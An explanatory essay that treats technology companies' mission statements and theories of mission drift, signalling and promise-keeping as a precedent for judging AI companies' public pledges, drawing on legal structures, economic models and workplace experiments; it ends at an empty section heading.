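# Technology company mission statements and mission drift as precedent for AI pledges

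## What mission statements promise and what counts as drift

A mission statement is a short public statement of what an organisation exists to do. It usually sets no deadline and offers no test of success. Companies, charities and universities publish them on their websites, and management researchers have long asked whether organisations' later actions closely match them. Outsiders speak of mission drift when they think an organisation has departed from its purpose.

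The leading AI companies have unusually large missions. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, compares statements from three of them. The mission of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. Anthropic, which makes Claude, commits "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Lévesque finds these aspirations remarkably similar, but concludes that all three companies put money first when it conflicts with their mission.

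Taken alone, the three statements about benefiting humanity give an outsider very little basis for predicting what each company will do. None specifies an act that the company will perform or refrain from, and almost any product with willing customers benefits some part of humanity. But DeepMind's statement is on its "about" page, OpenAI's is in a published list of principles, and Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates the company. For forecasting a company's conduct, where the statement appears probably matters more than its wording, because it determines what would count as breaking the promise and who could complain.

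### From motto to charter

The loosest kind of statement is the motto, such as Google's old "don't be evil", which expresses an attitude rather than a purpose. Google would break this motto by doing something evil, but a company and its critics will seldom agree on when that has happened.

Google's mission statement, to "organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful", gives a field of activity and a direction. Google DeepMind still uses these words to describe its parent company's work. If Google shut its search engine to everyone but paying subscribers, an outsider could fairly say it had broken its mission, since the information would no longer be universally accessible. For less drastic changes, it is hard to say whether the mission has been broken, because the statement sets no deadline and doesn't forbid Google from doing other things as well.

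Below the mission, companies often publish principles, or general rules for pursuing it. OpenAI (2026) lists five in its public policy agenda, and under the first, "democratization", it promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". A company could break a rule like that by, for instance, lobbying for a law that shut out its competitors. The fifth principle, adaptability, makes the others less binding. In *Our principles*, OpenAI reserves the right to update its positions and says it can imagine periods in which it would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", but it promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change. That promise may be the easiest part to check, because anyone with an old copy of the page could expose an unannounced edit.

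A pledge is a public promise of a particular act or restraint, specific enough that an outsider could in principle find it broken. The clearest pledges carry a date. Anyone could check, for example, whether a company had kept a promise to publish a safety report by 30 June. OpenAI's Charter contains a pledge with a trigger instead of a date. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and adds that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would break the pledge if a rival met the condition and OpenAI went on competing. This breach is easy to define but much harder to detect, because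 somebody has to judge that the rival shares the right values and that its odds have passed one half, and OpenAI leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

The most formal kind is a purpose in the company's charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code, the law under which most large US companies incorporate, requires directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. By contrast, when control of a traditional corporation is up for sale, its directors must single-mindedly seek the highest value reasonably available for stockholders, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains.

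But a board breaks a charter purpose only by failing to balance the public benefit against other interests, which is much narrower than failing to benefit humanity. A board that carefully weighed the public benefit and then chose the more profitable course has not obviously broken anything. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the effect as giving the company's board "legal latitude", which is closer to permission than to obligation. The general public also cannot sue over a breach. Under a neighbouring section of the code, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue or, in a listed company, those with at least 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

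The order from motto to charter therefore ranks statements by formality, which only roughly tracks how easily an outsider could detect a breach. A breach of a plain, dated pledge in a blog post is easier to detect than a breach of a charter's stated purpose.

### What counts as drift

Grimes, Williams and Zhao make the fullest attempt to define mission drift in *Anchors Aweigh*, an article in the *Academy of Management Review*. They treat a mission as a link between how an organisation sees itself and what it does. Outsiders learn about the mission from the published statement and the organisation's habits, and form an image of what is central and distinctive about the organisation. They define mission drift as a perceived discontinuity between the organisation's actions and that image.

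The definition makes drift depend on what the audience perceives, so an organisation that betrays its purpose in secret has not drifted until somebody notices. An organisation can also drift without contradicting anything it has published. When Disney released an adult-themed film, *Trenchcoat*, in the early 1980s, critics called it inappropriate for Disney because of what people had come to expect of the studio. The airline JetBlue, by contrast, appeared to contradict its stated mission. It described that mission as "bringing humanity back to air travel" while customers saw it as mistreating its passengers, and Grimes and colleagues report an estimated cost of nearly $30 million.

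Grimes and colleagues also distinguish between whether audiences see a change as authentic, meaning true to the organisation's image, and whether they see it as responsive, meaning suited to a changing world. The two judgements can vary independently. Blockbuster stayed loyal to video rental, even trying to buy its main rival, while Netflix was moving the business online; audiences found Blockbuster authentic enough but unresponsive. Google, by contrast, expanded into robotics, health and biotechnology, none of which its mission statement mentions. Grimes and colleagues think the public accepted this because the moves looked coordinated and intentional, like extensions of the company's identity. They propose that, in general, coordination makes a change look less inauthentic, and that changing the core of a business looks more responsive than changing peripheral parts. The article illustrates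 these propositions with cases but does not test them on data.

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, object that the theory of mission drift treats an organisation's mission as a single purpose that everybody understands, when most organisations pursue several. Some keep their purposes in separate units, so one audience sees a change as faithful to the mission while another sees it as betrayal. Others merge their purposes, which makes it unclear what to measure drift against. In their example, a nanotechnology start-up that shifts towards basic research may be drifting away from commerce or investing in later products.

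Some AI companies seem to be of the merged kind. OpenAI says in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society. Two observers who agree on all the facts of OpenAI's conduct can therefore disagree about whether a more powerful model is part of the mission or drift, because one accepts that theory and the other rejects it.

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also dispute the claim about intention. Earlier writers mostly used "drift" for slow, unintended change that people recognise only in hindsight, and they ask how drift would differ from ordinary strategy if deliberate change counted too. They cite research in which audiences punished clear, deliberate departures more harshly than accidental ones, which they tended to overlook or forgive. This is nearly the reverse of what Grimes and colleagues propose. Grimes and colleagues reply in *Beyond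 hybridity* that their account already covers organisations with many values, and they keep perception at the centre of the definition.

Mersland, Nyarko and Szafarz (2019) define drift more strictly, as a departure from the mission in an organisation's own published statement. They check for it directly in a sample of microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor clients. MicroCapital's summary of their paper distinguishes this from the more familiar sense of drift, in which a lender gradually loses interest in poor communities and becomes more interested in profit. Some definitions also include a cause. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal safeguards, and *Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies their term to AI companies. Comparison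 with the published text is useful to a forecaster because two people can do it and get the same answer, but it works only if the text is specific enough, which "benefit humanity" is not.

These definitions all leave open whether drift is bad, though the word suggests it is. In *Change Can Be Good*, a draft paper on nonprofits, Tremblay-Boire argues that the negative term has led researchers to overlook cases in which change serves an organisation's purpose. She calls such change mission adaptation. She also distinguishes two kinds of harmful drift. In programmatic drift, an organisation takes on activities that do not fit its mission because they bring in money. Her example is a food bank whose funder urges it to open a career counselling service, which is laudable but may pull resources away from the food bank's own goals. In administrative drift, the activities stay the same on paper,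 but fundraising and management crowd them out.

Tremblay-Boire argues that an organisation with one dominant funder risks programmatic drift, because that funder can dictate what it does, while an organisation with many funders risks administrative drift, because each wants its own reports. Pressure from funders does not always lead to drift. Of the 52 Canadian charities she consulted, 15 said that a funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an existing one. Only three had complied, and one of those later changed back. The sample is small, and she notes that charities have reason to play down their compliance.

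Adaptation differs from programmatic drift largely in the reason for the change. An organisation adapts when it revises its activities to serve its purpose in new circumstances, and drifts when it revises them for money. Outsiders can rarely observe these reasons, and an organisation that changes for money has a strong incentive to cite new circumstances instead.

### Wording against conduct

Outsiders can read a company's mission statement and observe at least some of its conduct, and either can change without the other. A hypothetical company called Fernway has the mission "free, accurate maps for everyone". It charges nothing, corrects its maps every week and sells no data about where its users go.

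| | Conduct kept | Conduct changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording kept** | Fernway leaves the sentence alone and goes on as before. | Fernway leaves the sentence alone and starts selling its users' travel records to insurers. |
| **Wording changed** | A new marketing chief cuts the sentence to "maps for everyone". The maps stay free and the weekly corrections continue. | Fernway deletes "free" and starts charging a monthly fee. |

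The bottom left cell shows why an edited sentence does not prove drift. People rewrite mission statements to shorten them, to modernise them or to satisfy a lawyer. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", whereas later versions use "long term benefit of humanity". Somebody at Anthropic may have changed their mind, but the edit alone doesn't show whether any of the company's decisions changed. A deleted idea may also survive in another document. Ebrahim notes in the Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses its mission, even after an edit removed the word from one version. An edit is a good reason to examine conduct. It may also matter later, because once Fernway has deleted "free", it can introduce a fee without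 contradicting anything on its website.

The top right cell shows that a company can drift without editing its mission statement. Fernway's maps are still free, accurate and open to everyone, so its conduct strictly matches the published text. But its users, who thought of Fernway as the map company that left them alone, would see a clear break with what it was known for. The vaguer the mission, the more a company can change its conduct without contradicting it. A company whose mission is to benefit humanity, for example, could cite that mission to defend either releasing its strongest model to everyone or withholding it.

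Even when words and conduct change together, as in the bottom right cell, it can be unclear whether the change is drift or adaptation. If Fernway uses the fee to map poor regions that no advertiser would pay for, Tremblay-Boire might well call the change adaptation.

The table leaves out the harm a company can do by carrying out its mission faithfully. Suppose Fernway keeps its mission statement and follows it so thoroughly that it publishes accurate locations for every building, including the refuges where people hide from violent partners. Fernway would not have drifted, but publishing those locations would put people in danger. An outsider who wants to know whether a company will be good for people therefore has to estimate both whether it will do what its mission describes and what will happen if it does. For AI companies, the second estimate may well be harder. OpenAI's Charter warns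 of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" but also commits the company to staying at the cutting edge. A critic who believes that this commitment feeds the race would object even if OpenAI kept it, which is a different criticism from accusing the company of drift.

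## What theory and experiments say about statements of intent

Economists who study signalling assess what a mission statement reveals to outsiders about a company by comparing how often sincere and insincere companies would make the same statement. Organisation theorists disagree about whether a statement can also change the company that makes it. Experimenters have tested whether promises and ethical messages change people's behaviour, though mostly with individuals and small sums of money.

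### How far a statement should move a forecast

Call a company committed if it will put its mission before profit when the two conflict, and uncommitted if it will not. Real companies fall somewhere in between, but two kinds are enough for the arithmetic. The likelihood ratio of a statement is how much more probable the statement is from a committed company than from an uncommitted one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

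odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the probability that the company is committed divided by the probability that it is not.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is committed, or odds of about 0.43. If 95% of committed companies and 85% of uncommitted ones publish a mission statement about benefiting the public, the likelihood ratio for such a statement is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12. Seeing one raises the odds to 0.48 and the probability to about 32%, so the outsider has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the company instead makes a pledge that is expensive to keep, which 50% of committed companies would make but only 10% of uncommitted ones. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds rise from 0.43 to 2.14 and the probability rises to about 68%.

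The same sums are easier to check by counting heads. Of 1,000 companies, 300 are committed and 700 are not.

| What the outsider observes | Committed companies | Uncommitted companies | Chance that such a company is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mission statement | 285 | 595 | 32% |
| No mission statement | 15 | 105 | 12.5% |
| A costly pledge | 150 | 70 | 68% |
| No costly pledge | 150 | 630 | 19% |

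All of these inputs are invented, so it matters which ones affect the result most. The pledge's overall popularity doesn't affect it. If only 25% of committed and 5% of uncommitted companies made the pledge, the ratio would still be 5 and the answer would still be 68%. The result is most sensitive to the share of uncommitted companies that make the pledge. If that share were 30% instead of 10%, the pledge would raise the probability only to 42%. Lowering the committed companies' share by the same 20 points would leave the answer at 56%. An outsider with limited time should therefore ask how easily a company that didn't mean the pledge could have made it.

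The starting belief matters as well. A sceptic who starts at 10% should end at about 36% after the costly pledge, and an optimist who starts at 60% should end at about 88%. The mission statement should raise their beliefs only to 11% and 63%.

In this example, having no mission statement is stronger evidence than having one. The probability that a company is committed falls from 30% to 12.5% if it has no statement, because uncommitted companies are three times as likely not to make one. But only 120 of the 1,000 companies have no statement. The outsider's beliefs after looking must average out to the belief before looking, so if nearly every company makes a statement, making one can raise the probability only slightly, and any large change must come from the few companies that don't.

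A sentence that most uncommitted companies use can only be weak evidence of commitment. If 85% of them use it, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.18, even if every committed company uses it too. That would raise the outsider's estimate that a company is committed from 30% to at most 33.5%. If every company uses the sentence, the ratio is exactly 1 and the estimate shouldn't change. Lévesque found the aspirations of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic remarkably similar, and wording that they share can't be a reason to trust one of them more than another.

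Once the outsider has seen a statement in one place, seeing it in four others adds hardly any evidence, because a company that puts a sentence on its website will usually repeat it in its blog posts and its chief executive's speeches, whether or not it is committed. If the five statements were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, together they would raise the probability that the company is committed from 30% to about 43%.

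### When cheap talk informs

Uncommitted companies can copy a mission statement because it is cheap talk, meaning that a company loses nothing directly by making the statement or breaking it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model, in which a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that people respond to such messages, and that their response can hurt a speaker who has misled them. They reject both the view that cheap talk is worthless and the view that it reliably leads people to the best outcome.

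In Farrell and Rabin's example, a company called Rayco is hiring Sally for one of two jobs. Rayco wants her in the demanding job if she is very able and in the easy one if she is less able. If Sally would be bored in a job that was too easy and miserable in one that was too hard, she wants the same thing as Rayco, so she will tell the truth about her ability and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

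Mission statements seem to contain both kinds of talk. When Google announced that it wanted to organise the world's information, outsiders could reasonably believe that this was its line of business. Google had little reason to mislead them, since doing so would have attracted the wrong engineers. A claim to put humanity first is more like Sally's claim in the second version, because a company would like regulators, customers and recruits to believe it whether or not the company is committed to it.

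Sobel and Crawford's main result concerns the middle ground, where the sender wants to exaggerate but only somewhat. They show that the sender then reports only a broad range into which the truth falls. A simple case shows why. Suppose companies' true commitment, t, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each company would like the public to believe t + b, where b is the exaggeration it wants. It doesn't want more than that, because too good a reputation would bring demands it could not meet. There are two possible messages, "fairly committed" and "very committed", and companies below some cutoff x send the weaker one. The public, knowing this, takes those companies to be at the middle of their range, x/2, and takes the others to be at (1 + x)/2. A company exactly at the cutoff must find the two messages equally attractive, so the belief it wants, x + b, has to lie midway between them:

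x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

If b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. A company at 0.2 would like the public to place it at 0.3, but its only choices are 0.15 and 0.65. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.3, it honestly sends the weaker message. As b grows, the cutoff falls, reaching zero at b = 0.25. Every company then calls itself very committed, and the phrase carries no information. AI companies describe their purpose in the largest terms available, as the good of humanity, which suggests that they are close to this point.

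According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a sender can reveal everything if sender and receiver want the same thing, but if their interests are strictly opposed, the outcome is no better than babbling, in which messages have no connection with the truth. Babbling is always logically possible, even when interests align, because a sender has no reason to be accurate if the receiver doesn't listen. Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language rarely behave like that. Listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

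A mission is usually a statement about the future, and Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants people to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once people believe it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. If someone tells a friend "I'm off to Eatery 2" because they hope to eat together, the message passes both tests. A promise to work hard on a joint project fails both if the speaker would gain by slacking no matter what the partner does.

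Some promises are self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm telling its rival, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each would punish cheating by returning to full production, keeping the deal can be in both firms' interest, so the offer is self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because a firm that planned to cheat would also want its rival to cut back. An AI company's offer to slow down if its competitors do may have the same structure. Farrell and Rabin are less sure than some theorists that such an offer is empty, and note that antitrust law forbids competitors to discuss prices, which would be an odd rule if those discussions had no effect.

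By these tests, "we exist to benefit humanity" isn't self-signalling. It is self-committing if being believed gives the company a reason to follow through, for example because customers and staff chose the company for its mission and would leave if it abandoned that mission.

### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act or promise that an uncommitted organisation would find too expensive to imitate. The theory comes from Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973), which treats education as a signal of ability. In Spence's simplest case, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make workers more productive, but an amount y costs able workers only y/2 and costs the others y. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so that meeting the requirement raises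 a worker's pay by 1. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, meeting it costs able workers less than the raise and the others more, so only able workers get the education and employers can tell the two groups apart.

A signal is useful only if it is more burdensome for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. If education were equally burdensome for everyone, either everyone would get it or nobody would. A lavish advertising campaign about a company's values is therefore poor evidence of those values, since it costs an insincere company no more than a sincere one.

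Fernway, the imaginary map company, could pledge never to sell records of where its users go. Suppose a trustworthy reputation is worth $100 million to any map company, and the pledge would cost Fernway $20 million if it had little interest in selling the records but $300 million if it had been planning to sell them. Fernway would then make the pledge only if it had little interest in selling. But if users became so worried about privacy that the reputation was worth $400 million, Fernway would make the pledge either way, so the pledge would no longer be evidence of its intentions. A pledge can therefore lose its value as evidence just when the public cares most about the issue.

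The $300 million figure also assumes that Fernway would have to keep its word. If it could sell the records in secret, the pledge would cost it nothing and would be cheap talk. The cost to an insincere company depends on whether outsiders would detect a breach and what they could do about it. This is why some founders choose a legal form, such as a nonprofit, that limits what they can later take out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Most promises fall between these extremes, including a corporate pledge whose breach critics could expose after a few years, causing some embarrassment and resignations.

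### Decoupling and aspirational talk

The discussion so far has treated a company's statement only as a sign of whether the company is committed. Organisation theorists ask whether the statement itself changes the company, and two schools give nearly opposite answers.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the pessimistic theory in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977). They argue that organisations adopt many policies and structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, and that these often conflict with getting the work done. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy but not following it in daily practice. Managers can do this without lying, since they may sincerely approve of the policy and avoid looking closely at whether anyone follows it.

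Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell extended the idea in "From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk" (2012). They distinguish between organisations that don't carry out their policies and organisations that carry them out diligently but achieve little, because the policies are only weakly connected to the goal. An AI company might, for example, run every safety test its rules require, even though those tests can't detect the dangers that matter. An outsider who checked only whether the company had followed its rules would find nothing wrong.

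If decoupling is the right account, companies should adopt mission language when outside pressure rises, and rivals' statements should become more alike. A company's conduct should change little after adoption, and the gap between words and conduct should be widest where outsiders can't inspect the work.

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, takes an optimistic view of what companies say about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the social and environmental programmes they take on voluntarily. It argues that a gap between words and actions is not necessarily bad, because talk is a kind of action and an unmet ambition can stimulate improvement. A company that announces only what it already does gives people no higher standard to hold it to. If this view is right, the gap should narrow over time, and there should be evidence that the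 talk helped narrow it, such as employees citing the statement in arguments and using it to win budgets.

Lisa Koep's interviews with CSR professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US offer some support for this. One executive told her that public statements act as a "commitment device". According to Emerald Publishing, she found that such statements trigger action inside an organisation and create accountability outside it. But people who work in CSR have an interest in believing that CSR statements matter, and interviews can't show what their companies would have done without making them.

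The idea also needs a time limit. Without a deadline, a company can call itself aspirational forever, because any gap between its words and conduct is compatible with the claim that conduct will eventually catch up. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk (2020)*, a conceptual article, accepts that managers' ambitious talk can attract attention and scrutiny from an organisation's members, but argues that if managers only keep repeating it, tensions build and members disengage. As an alternative, it proposes "agonistic rhetoric", roughly talk that leaves room for open argument. If this is right, an outsider should pay less attention to how ambitious a mission is than to whether employees can publicly say that the company is falling short of it.

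Criticism may also discourage specific commitments. In *Timely hypocrisy* (2020), Christensen and colleagues observe that inconsistencies of all sorts can now lead audiences to moralise and see hypocrisy. A company that expects to be attacked for every shortfall has a reason to choose vaguer words, which would protect it from its critics but leave them nothing specific to demand.

### Staff who came for the mission

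A mission could also bind a company through the people it hires. "Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents" (2005), by Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, models workers who care about what their organisation is for. Those who share its mission work hard without large bonuses, so organisations and workers do better when they match. Besley and Ghatak add that this matching can entrench resistance to innovation. That is a drawback for an organisation that needs to change, but a safeguard for outsiders who fear that it will abandon its mission. A company whose employees believe in its mission would face resignations and protests if it abandoned that mission, and Google's employees have protested. The model therefore predicts that a mission will attract applicants who share it, that they will accept less pay, and that the company will find the mission hard to drop.

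Experiments support the first two predictions. Burbano (2014) hired people for real short-term jobs in online labour markets and randomly varied what they learned about the employer's social responsibility. Workers who learned of a corporate social responsibility programme accepted lower wages and more often did extra work that was not required for payment. The better workers responded more strongly.

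For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up their own data-collection firm and drew on more than 1,100 job seekers. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, some people who asked about the job received an email describing it as data entry, while others read that the data entry would benefit underprivileged children. The firm also offered some people $11 an hour and others $15. Mentioning the social purpose raised the number interested in the job by 26%, while the higher wage raised it by 33%. The firm hired 170 part-time workers in 12 US cities, and those recruited with the social purpose worked faster and for longer hours.

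These results also weaken the mission as a signal, because if a social purpose recruits almost as well as a pay rise of more than a third, an uncommitted company can save a great deal of money by claiming to have one. Applicants seem alert to this. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (Cassar and Meier, 2017) argues that workers treat a firm's charitable gestures as evidence of what kind of firm it is, and that gestures made for profit can backfire. In the experiment that Chicago Booth Review reports, about 3,000 temporary workers wrote advertising slogans for a pharmaceutical distributor. When the employer offered no charitable donation, 61% went on to write a second set, compared with 52% when it offered one. Making the donation conditional on the extra work lowered the figure further.

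None of these experiments tests the third prediction, which matters most for mission drift. The employers used a purpose to recruit people and never tried to abandon it, so the workers had nothing to resist.

### Promises between strangers

If people were as selfish as the simplest economic models assume, a free and unenforceable promise would have no effect on anyone. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested this at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 15 sessions of 24 to 36 people. They paired strangers, A and B, to play a game once for real money. If A stays out, each gets $5. If A goes in, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10 whatever the result, and A gets $12 unless the die shows a one. An A who ends up with nothing can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one. A selfish B would never roll,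 and an A who knew this would stay out.

Without any communication, 20 of 45 Bs (44%) chose to roll. When B could first write A a message, 28 of 42 (67%) did. When A could write to B instead, only 39% of Bs rolled, so the increase depended on the statement coming from B. Charness and Dufwenberg repeated the test with a safer alternative for A, paying each player $7 if A stayed out, and letting B write a message raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25% to 49%.

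Of the 48 Bs who used their message to promise to roll, 38 (79%) did. Of the 43 who sent another message or none, 14 (33%) rolled. So 73% of the 52 Bs who rolled had promised to, compared with 26% of the 39 who did not roll. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.9, which would raise a forecast from 30% to about 55%. That is far higher than the ratio invented for the mission statement and well below the one invented for the costly pledge. The estimate is also shaky, because the ratio is 1.5 in the $5 version alone and 5.2 in the $7 version.

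Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt aversion, the idea that people dislike letting others down and dislike it more when the others expected more. Let τ be the chance of rolling that B thinks A is counting on, and γ be B's sensitivity to guilt. A then expects about 10τ dollars, so by not rolling B disappoints A by that amount. B will roll if

14 − γ × 10τ < 10, which means γ > 0.4/τ.

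If B thinks A sees only a 50% chance that B will roll, B needs a sensitivity above 0.8 to roll. If a promise has raised A's expectation to 80%, a sensitivity above 0.5 is enough. Consistent with this, Bs who rolled in the $5 version with messages guessed on average that A put the chance of rolling at 73%, while Bs who didn't roll guessed 45%.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, disagrees about the cause. He designed an experiment to separate the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectations it raises, and found that expectations could not account for the result. He concludes that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. The basic finding looks solid whichever explanation is right. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind rerun of that paper's experiment, meant to rule out that people kept their word to impress the experimenter.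 The new data were statistically indistinguishable from the original.

Why people keep promises matters more for a company than it does in the laboratory. If they do so because they would feel guilty about disappointing others, a mission statement binds executives more tightly the more the public relies on it. If they do so because they like to keep their own word, it binds the founder who gave it, but perhaps not a successor who never promised anything. Both motives depend on a person's conscience, and large companies often divide a decision among many people, each of whom can feel that someone else made the promise.

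### Ethical messages at work

Companies also address mission statements to their employees, and several experiments test whether such messages change employees' behavior. The two largest sets of results conflict.

For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 online workers to transcribe images. According to Chicago Booth Review, the workers received part of their pay in advance, so they could easily take the money and do nothing, or report that readable images were unreadable. Some also read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes, and this led 24% more workers to shirk. List and Momeni attribute the increase to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. In a further experiment, they moved money from wages to charity. Cheating rose by 25% when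 the donation replaced 5% of the wage and by 53% when it replaced 29%, though the pay cut itself might also have led workers to cheat more.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, raise a serious objection to this finding. They note that the main effect in the 2017 working paper was statistically significant only when the employer described the donation as made "on behalf of all workers". That phrasing invites workers to take credit for the donation, and most companies don't describe their programmes that way.

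Burbano and Chiles's own later experiment, described in detail in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (2022), used more ordinary corporate language. They paid 3,907 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, $1.50 each to copy information into the contact forms on five interior designers' websites. Workers could earn bonuses by telephoning the designers. Burbano and Chiles secretly owned the websites and telephone numbers, so they knew who had done the work and who was lying. They randomly assigned workers to read that the company strove to be honest, ethical and fair, that it gave 5% of its profits to the community and the environment, or neither statement. Some workers also read that the company would check 5% of the jobs.

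Both kinds of message about values reduced misconduct, but not by much. Of the workers who saw no message, 22% skipped at least one website and 10.7% claimed a bonus they had not earned. After adjusting for workers' characteristics, Burbano and Chiles estimate that the messages cut skipping by about three percentage points. Among workers who stayed on the page long enough to have probably read the message, skipping fell by three to seven points, depending on the message and the statistical model. False bonus claims fell by two to five points.

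When workers also expected checks, the messages about values added almost nothing, most clearly for false bonus claims. Burbano and Chiles suspect that checking made workers feel distrusted. Without the threat of checks, 78.1% agreed that the employer trusted its workers, compared with 72.3% when checks were threatened. But they concede that the messages and the checks may be substitutes. If so, messages about values matter most where nobody is checking, which would be some comfort to outsiders because much of what happens inside an AI company is hard to check.

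The opposing results may not contradict each other. A worker who reads "we gave this money on your behalf" may already feel virtuous, while one who reads "we try to be honest here" learns what the employer expects. Most mission statements resemble the second message, but telling engineers every day that they are saving the world may be closer to the first.

Professional codes of ethics did worse. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 ethical dilemmas. Some were first explicitly told to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. The instruction made no observable difference, though Murphy-Hill called keeping such a code up to date "admirable" in a statement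 from NC State (2018), the researchers' university.

This is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. As a rough guide, detecting a fall from 20% to 17% in the share of people who misbehave takes about 2,600 people in each group, far more than the 168 in this study. The participants also only reported what they would do, and had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. They may have already known the right answers, in which case the code could add nothing. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research, notes that, in the same data, participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. Developers may learn more from a concrete scandal than from a general principle, but the sample was very small and the researchers did not assign the news stories at random.

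### From short tasks to companies

The main advantage of these experiments is random assignment. Companies that publish ethical statements differ in many ways from those that don't, whereas Burbano and Chiles's workers differed, on average, only in what they had read. The experiments can therefore show that words alone sometimes change behaviour, which a strict reading of cheap-talk theory would rule out for selfish people. They can also suggest which words work, since a promise to do a particular thing had a large effect and general language about values had a small one.

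The experiments are much less informative about how long the effect lasts. Burbano and Chiles's task took an estimated five to ten minutes, so workers probably still remembered the message when they finished. A mission statement has to work for decades, on people who may have stopped noticing it in their first week. The temptations in the experiments are also tiny. Breaking a promise in Charness and Dufwenberg's game earned B an extra $4, no matter when B decided. The game doesn't capture how a company's temptation can grow from almost nothing to billions of dollars after it has made its promise.

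A further limitation of the experiments on ethical messages is that List and Momeni, like Burbano and Chiles, counted offences by workers against their employer. The fear about AI companies is that the employer will wrong the public, possibly with the help of loyal and hard-working staff. A message that makes employees more honest towards the company could even increase that risk if it also makes them more willing to believe that whatever the company does must serve its mission.

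Researchers cannot randomly assign missions to large companies and wait ten years for the results. Evidence at that scale has to come from companies that chose their own missions, and those companies differ in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

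## Large studies comparing what companies say with what they do

People remember some corporate missions because the companies broke them. In *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Sull, Turconi and Sull (2020) point out that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Barclays all listed ethics or integrity among their core values in the years before their scandals came to light, and that Boeing listed integrity, quality and safety. But 65% of the large companies in their study list integrity as a value, so four companies picked at random would all list it about 18% of the time. We therefore can't tell from these scandals whether companies that advertise integrity behave any worse than companies that don't.

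Readers also can't tell from famous cases how often companies abandon their missions. Suppose 1,000 companies publish missions and 50 later abandon them. Journalists write about 30 of those 50 and about 20 of the 950 that kept theirs. A reader who knew only the press coverage would think that 60% of missions fail, when the true figure is 5%. Press coverage can also make failure look rarer than it is, because a company may drop a commitment so quietly that nobody writes about it. To estimate how often companies do as they say, researchers have to choose companies without regard to how things turned out, then measure words and conduct in the same way for all of them.

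### Advertised values and what employees see

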